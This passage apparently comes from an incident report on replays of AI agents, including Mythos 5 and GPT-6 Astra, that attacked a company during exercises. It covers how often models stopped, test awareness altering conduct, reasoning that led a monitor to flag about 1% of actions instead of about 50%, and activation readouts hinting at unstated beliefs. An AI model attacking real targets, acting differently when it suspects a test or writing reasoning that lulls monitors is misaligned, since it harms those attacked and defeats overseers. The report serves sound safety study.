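A single event can also mislead in the other direction. The research model's decision to stop made it look more likely to act on the fact that the company was real than it proved to be in replays. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. It never backed off when the company name was fictitious, so the real name probably mattered, but it was far from enough to make the model stop reliably. If each further ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would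 stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰), but if the chances aren't independent, it might continue indefinitely.

A model that suspects a replay is simulated is correct, and if it attacks for that reason, it hasn't ignored the harm, because there isn't any. In AISI's replays of the incident, Mythos 5 considered whether its tools' results were simulated only 9% of the time, so this suspicion probably doesn't explain its behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is much harder to interpret, because it stated in 89% of the wider exercises that the results were fabricated. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the incident.

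Suspecting a test of its *conduct* can instead make a model behave better. Newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5 in AISI's exercises, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in such a test. AISI therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to situations the models believe are real.

The investigators relied mainly on the agents' written reasoning, which can mislead the people and programs that read it. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript. When the investigators removed the model's reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the situation as one where nothing real was at stake.

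Anthropic also used a tool that turns activations into descriptions in English. For 19% of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real. This might mean the model had doubts it didn't write down. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and, like a probe, it may pick up information the model doesn't use. Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.
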